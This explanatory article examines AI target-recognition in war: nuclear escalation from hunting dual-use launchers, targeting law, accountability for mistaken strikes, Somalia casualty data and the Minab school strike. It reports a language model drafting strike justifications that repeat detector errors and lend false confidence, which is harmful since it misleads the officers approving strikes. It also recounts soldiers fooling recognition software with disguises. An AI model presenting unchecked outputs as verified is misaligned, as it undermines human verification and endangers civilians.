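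For a small nuclear state with weak air defences, these obstacles are much lower. But Ludvik points out that stronger enemies have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers before, and that none of those crises ended in such an attack. He credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography for this. He also notes that would-be attackers strongly preferred to use conventional weapons, which makes improvements in finding and destroying launchers with those weapons more worrying.

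### One launcher, two kinds of missile

Some launchers can carry missiles with either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. 38 North estimates that North Korea has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles of this kind, and an unknown number of truck-mounted cruise missiles that could also carry either warhead.

Recognition software can correctly identify a missile launcher without showing whether its warhead is nuclear, which is the most important fact about it. The camera records the truck and perhaps the missile, but not the warhead inside. Even a detector that never mistook a lorry for a launcher would have this problem, and an officer could learn nothing about the warhead from its confidence score.

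Suppose 20 of 200 identical launchers carry nuclear missiles, and the attacker wants to hit only conventional ones but can't tell them apart. If it strikes ten launchers at random, the chance that it destroys at least one nuclear launcher is about 66%. If it strikes 50, the chance is 99.8%, and it destroys an average of five nuclear launchers, a quarter of the nuclear force.

The defender can't tell from its losses what the attacker intends. An attacker who only wants to stop conventional missile fire would also destroy radars, bomb command posts and watch tunnel exits, and the defender would expect the same steps at the start of a disarming attack. Geist and Lohn give three ways a conventional threat to nuclear launchers could lead to nuclear war: the defender might fire before it loses its weapons, retaliate after a failed disarming strike, or use a weapon by accident during the crisis.

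Even a slow hunt for launchers can give the defender a deadline. If the defender loses 10% of its remaining launchers every day, a force of 20 nuclear launchers falls below five on the fourteenth day. A government that thinks it needs five to deter an invasion has to decide what to do before then, and may act much earlier because it doesn't know how many launchers it has left.

The defender's options can all make matters worse. If it sends the launchers out of their bases, they become harder to find all at once, but the crews have to drive past the drones, and the attacker may think they are preparing to fire. If it gives field commanders the authority to fire, an attack on the leadership can no longer prevent retaliation, but more people can start a nuclear war. Geist and Lohn describe a Soviet system, Perimetr, that would have passed launch authority to field commanders automatically while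 leaving the decision to launch to a person. If some Iranian missile units acted on their own initiative in 2026, as Hoffmann thinks, units with nuclear missiles could do the same, and a single unit could start a nuclear war.

Fear that its mobile launchers will be hunted can also change a state's forces in peacetime. Geist and Lohn think that Russia's worry about its mobile launchers helped push it back towards large missiles in silos. Those missiles are unlikely to survive a first strike, so Russia would be under pressure to launch them while an attack was still under way. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argued that AI could cause arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times even if it never undermines deterrence.

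How North Korea will respond to the Iran war is uncertain. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* (2026) suggests that the war may lead North Korea to use nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, but also that Iran's launchers showed the value of dispersal. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026), published during the fighting, expects more decoys and possibly many smaller bunkers. It cautions that the lessons North Korea might draw are hard to predict without knowing how much of Iran's force was in tunnels and how much was in the field before the attacks. More decoys and bunkers would be the safer response because they protect launchers without requiring anyone to fire early.

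Conventional attacks near nuclear forces may already have happened. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons could hit nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. It states that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but that passage doesn't identify the site or the weapon, so it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but one case can't show how a government would react to losing launchers day after day.

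An attacker could lower the risk by referring every strike on a dual-use launcher to a more senior commander, who would weigh both the danger of escalation and the accuracy of the label. Referral takes time, though, and the launcher may stay on its pad for only ten minutes. The defender could use different vehicles for nuclear missiles and keep them at separate bases, but this would show an enemy which trucks to look for in a disarming strike. Conventional launchers would also lose the protection they get when an attacker fears hitting a nuclear one.

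Geist and Lohn propose verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike at least a certain distance from mobile launchers. Such a limit works best for short-range weapons. A large drone that can stay airborne for 35 hours can take off from far outside the limit and still wait over a tunnel, so an agreement would have to restrict where drones fly as well as where they are based.

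## Who answers for a mistaken strike

A mistaken strike on a truck is far more likely to kill civilians than to start a nuclear war. Suppose a drone's software labels a fuel tanker parked beside a highway as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.9. The label and position pass automatically to a strike-management system, which proposes sending an armed drone that is three minutes away. An officer looks at the picture for 40 seconds and approves. The strike kills the driver and three people at a roadside stall.

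Something similar may have happened in Syria in October 2019. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the British monitoring group Airwars, describes an American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who said his friends had been driving him home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

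### The tanker under the law of targeting

The main written rules on targeting are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. Most of its targeting rules are also customary law, which binds states that never joined it, although governments disagree about some details.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives. A launcher is one, but a tanker that supplies petrol stations normally isn't. Lawyers judge the officer by the information reasonably available at the time, so an honest mistake does not automatically break this rule. Under the protocol, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. A similar presumption covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and, arguably, a lorry on a public road.

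Like anyone who plans or decides on an attack, the officer must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. When a missile is already upright on a truck, the officer may have only a few seconds. But a tanker that has stood still for an hour doesn't require a decision in 40 seconds. The officer could have asked for a radar image or earlier footage showing where the tanker came from. Faster software therefore makes this duty more demanding, because an alert that arrives five minutes sooner makes five more minutes of checking feasible.

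Proportionality applies once the attacker has good grounds to consider the target military. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. An officer who believes the tanker is a launcher about to fire at a city may accept a risk to three people at a stall. If the label is wrong, that calculation fails, because the strike has no military advantage and the driver is a civilian too. The officer can't account for doubt about the tanker by counting it as a fraction of a launcher and weighing that fraction against the bystanders. The duty to verify requires the officer to deal with that doubt first.

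Even after approving a strike, the attacker must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the supposed launcher is a fuel tanker, and its driver connects a hose to a petrol station's tank while the weapon is on its way, somebody has to notice and divert the weapon. If nobody is assigned to watch, the mistake will go unnoticed. A commander who arranges the work that way has arguably failed to take feasible precautions even before the weapon is released.

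### What a confidence score can contribute

A score of 0.9 is a good reason to look at the tanker. It may also be evidence that the tanker is a launcher, depending on how the software performs in that place and how rare launchers are there. On the highway in the earlier example, more than nine in ten alerts were false, while about nine in ten at the tunnel mouth were correct.

The law gives no percentage at which doubt becomes acceptable, so even nine-in-ten certainty may not be enough. Governments can set a stricter standard by policy, as the United States did in Somalia. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article in The Intercept, reports that until 2017 strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed.

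Verification requires evidence other than the score, such as the vehicle's route or an image from a second sensor. The score describes only one vehicle in one image, not the people at the stall or what the driver does two minutes later, so it is useless for judging proportionality or deciding whether to cancel the strike.

Language models can add a step that looks like a check on the detector. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. If the justification assumes the detector's label is correct, it repeats any error in that label, and an officer who reads both still has only one piece of evidence.

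### State, commander, officer, tester, developer

The state answers for what its armed forces do if it has broken an international obligation, and nobody has to prove that a particular soldier meant harm. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, accepts that standard but points out that it leaves a loophole for accidents. If the officer had made every feasible check and still mistaken a very misleading tanker for a launcher, the state might owe the victims' families nothing.

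Families of people killed in a mistaken strike also have few places to bring a claim. After the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, a US appeals court dismissed a suit against the government and the companies that helped build the ship's combat system. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

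A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be directly guilty. A commander can also answer for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. That second rule often doesn't apply in cases like the tanker, because a subordinate officer's honest mistake isn't a crime.

It is better to look for fault in the commander's preparations. Commanders decide where to use the software, how many people check its alerts and how long each check may take. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited in Bot Mutiny, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. A commander who knew of such results and still gave officers 40 seconds to check each alert in an unfamiliar region could have foreseen the mistakes.

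An officer who approves a mistaken strike commits the war crime of attacking civilians only if the act was wilful. Crootof argues that nobody should be criminally liable without a wilful act. Some international judges have counted recklessness as wilful, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, but ordinary carelessness isn't enough. An officer who reasonably believed the target was correctly labelled meets neither standard.

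Military discipline can punish carelessness, but it usually clears an officer who followed the rules. An American strike in Somalia in 2018 killed a woman, Luul, and a child, Mariam. Pentagon investigators acknowledged both deaths but found that the attackers had followed standard procedure, according to Sahan Journal. Such a finding may be fair to the officer, but it leaves open whether the procedure was good enough, which is a question for the people who wrote it.

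Testers are at fault if they hide bad results or approve software without trying it in the conditions where it will be used. They rarely face criminal charges, because they would normally need to have knowingly helped with a crime. Their tests may also have been sound, but a commander later used the software in a place the tests didn't cover.

A test can miss a system's weaknesses if the people in it behave as expected. Crootof recounts an American military experiment in which eight Marines got past software trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. Launcher crews have much stronger reasons to try such tricks, so a tester who uses only undisguised trucks leaves out the most important condition.

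The developer of a civilian product might have to pay damages for a dangerous defect, but Crootof writes that American military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences. Responsibility then depends on the contract. Two people familiar with the Maven contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information fed into the system (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). They added that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

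A developer can also warn its customer that a system is unreliable. By Crootof's account, Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A clear warning strengthens the case against anyone who ignores it, but punishing the company that gave it makes future warnings less likely.

### Whether responsibility disappears between them

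Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody can answer for the deaths a machine causes. The argument was made about weapons that choose their own targets, and it starts from the premise that somebody must be able to answer for each person killed in a war. It holds that the developer can't, because the customer knew the software made mistakes and nobody could predict what it would do with a particular truck. The commander can't either, because he couldn't predict or control what the software did, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The argument concludes that if nobody can answer for the deaths, using the weapon is wrong even when it makes few mistakes.

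The argument is weaker for software that only recommends targets, because a person approves each strike. But that person may be blamed despite having had little control. The officer in the tanker case didn't choose the threshold, the training images or the pace of work. If investigators look only at the officer, the other people who shaped the decision won't be held responsible, and the next officer will work under the same conditions.

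The usual answer is that commanders and states remain liable for the systems they field. Nobody can predict which tanker truck the software will mistake for a launcher, but a well-run test can show roughly how many mistakes to expect. An air force that approves strikes on evidence with a known error rate of one in ten has accepted that rate, much as it accepts the known scatter of its bombs. It can be held responsible for that decision even if no individual could have foreseen a particular death.

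Using a system with a known error rate isn't automatically unlawful. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and even a careful force will make mistakes. This gap in accountability for accidents in war existed long before AI. Software widens it by allowing more strikes and by dividing each decision among more people and companies. Crootof proposes to close part of it by compensating harmed civilians without requiring proof of a crime. This would give families recognition and some money, and give the military a reason to learn from its mistakes. It would not punish anyone, and she says it wouldn't prevent war crimes.

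### The rules in December 2026

States that joined the 1977 protocol must review new weapons, and new means or methods of warfare, to determine whether using them would be illegal. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The treaty doesn't specify whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method". There is a good case that it is, because it influences which people and objects a force attacks, but a government can read the words more narrowly. A review also covers only the version of the software that existed at the time, and developers may retrain a detector many times afterwards.

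The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to undergo realistic testing and to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A drone that finds a launcher but leaves the choice of target to an operator counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need that extra approval. The directive may not treat targeting software on a headquarters computer as a weapon system, so a mistaken strike could result from software that the strictest rules don't cover.

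Israel's stated policy against autonomous decisions by AI covers software that recommends targets, since it leaves the decision to people, but no outsider can enforce the policy. In 2023, the United States organised a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, but it isn't legally binding. More than 50 countries had signed by April 2024, but Israel, Russia and China had not, according to Fortune (2024).

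The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. Member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

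About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations.

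Even a binding treaty might not apply to the tanker case. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the talks concern systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. Bot Mutiny reports The Intercept's interpretation that Maven would fall outside the UN definition, which requires one system to both select and strike targets.

That wording could also fail to cover a more automated chain, in which one machine selects a truck and automatically passes the target to another that fires. No person approves the strike, yet neither machine both selects and fires. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the definition to the whole chain. Existing law on distinction and precautions applies whatever the talks produce.

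### Somalia before and after Maven

There is little evidence on whether targeting software has raised or lowered civilian deaths. In principle, it could lower them by preventing some misidentifications. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

In an investigation published on 18 November 2026, Shabibi looked for such an effect in Somalia, where American forces began using Maven in December 2017. He compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's introduction there with those in the two years after. Deaths per strike can be calculated from the figures in Bot Mutiny.

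| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier average per strike. A higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with only 64 strikes in the earlier period, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

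The study can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the near-certainty rule. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi couldn't compare strikes with and without it.

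Maven may still have contributed to civilian harm. One of its purposes was to find more targets, and more strikes can kill more civilians in total even if each is more accurate. The study supports Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, but it doesn't show that the software caused any.

Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but didn't address the figures. Bot Mutiny found no Pentagon response in the article. The American military's count for Somalia was far lower than Airwars'. According to The Intercept (2020), the military acknowledged in early 2020 only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks, the woman and child killed in 2018.

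### The school in Minab

Investigators have examined the Minab school strike more closely than any other recent targeting error, though it involved neither a launcher nor a drone's detector. The strike followed an outdated intelligence record. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 175.

Reporters could not at first establish whether AI had played a role. On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in a letter whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. They had no official explanation when Military Times reported on the letter twelve days later.

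Outside groups worked mainly from images and public statements. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 public satellite images from the past 25 years, but Iran's internet shutdown kept its researchers from speaking safely with witnesses. Amnesty International UK reported that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound, and concluded that American forces had failed to take feasible precautions. Such evidence can show that a building was a school and that the missile hit where it was aimed, but not what an officer saw on a screen.

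The Pentagon's inquiry had access to that information, but the Pentagon has not released it. Officials involved told the Los Angeles Times in September that a series of smaller failures had led to the strike. The order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. Some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven. The school, still wrongly classified, was among the targets recommended for the first day.

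Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed the site. The department had cut those teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from ten people to one. A review wasn't mandatory, and officials couldn't say whether one would have caught the error. But satellite images showed signs of a school by 2018, and a person asked to look for civilians would have had a good chance of noticing them.

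The same month, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. The mission's report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

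In April, Crootof had treated the strike as a preventable accident, which would fall below the criminal standard because recklessness can be a crime but negligence usually isn't. The mission's view is easier to defend now that officials have described how long the signs were visible. To convict an individual, though, a prosecutor would have to show what that person knew, and the relevant knowledge was spread among several people. CNN has reported that commanders approved some strikes despite warnings about old records, which could be important if one of those warnings concerned the school.

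AI's role is clearer than it was in March, but still limited. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that software decided on its own to attack. In late October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). On the available evidence, Maven made it faster to act on a false record and gave some users unwarranted confidence that the record had been checked.

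### What an investigator would need

Sometimes the military can't tell whether software was involved in a strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, including rocket launchers. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing nearby. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that computer vision had helped to identify targets for the strikes. The military later sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

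According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), when reporters asked about the software, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology. The family told Airwars they had received no compensation from the US military.

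To find out why the tanker's driver died, an investigator would need several records from the night of the strike.

| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Full images from before and after the alert | Whether the tanker resembled a launcher, and whether the people at the stall were visible |
| Software version and threshold | Whether the same software repeats the mistake, and whether anyone had tested that version |
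| Label and score in each system | Whether a doubtful detection had turned into a firm one on the way |
| Times of detection, alert, approval, release and impact | How long the officer had, and how much of that time they used |
| The officer's screen at the moment of approval | Which warnings and images the officer could see |
| The officer's reasons, written down at the time | Which checks the officer made |
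| Alerts that the officer rejected | Whether the officer ever refused a proposal |

Who is at fault depends on what these records show. If the detector's score was 0.55 but the officer's screen showed only the word "launcher", the fault lies mostly with whoever connected the systems. If the screen showed the low score and the people at the stall, the officer has much more to explain. If the software had never been tested on tankers, the testers and the commander who used it anyway would have to explain why.

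Memory is a poor substitute for recorded data. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, crew members remembered it descending towards them, but the ship's data showed that it had been climbing. Even with those recordings, writers disagree about the combat system's role. Crootof says the system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it, which is the opposite of Kahn and colleagues' account.

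Storage is a minor obstacle. A minute of compressed video at 5 megabits a second takes up about 38 megabytes, so the 55 daily alerts in the highway example would need around 2 gigabytes a day. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the images and scores reveal what the sensors can do. An inspector with a security clearance could examine them and publish only the findings.

Marking AI's contribution is also practical. By 2025, the US agency for satellite imagery used AI so routinely that it created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI, according to Airwars. If every targeting system had kept such a label attached to each target in February 2024, Central Command could have checked whether software had picked out the car beside al-Rawi.
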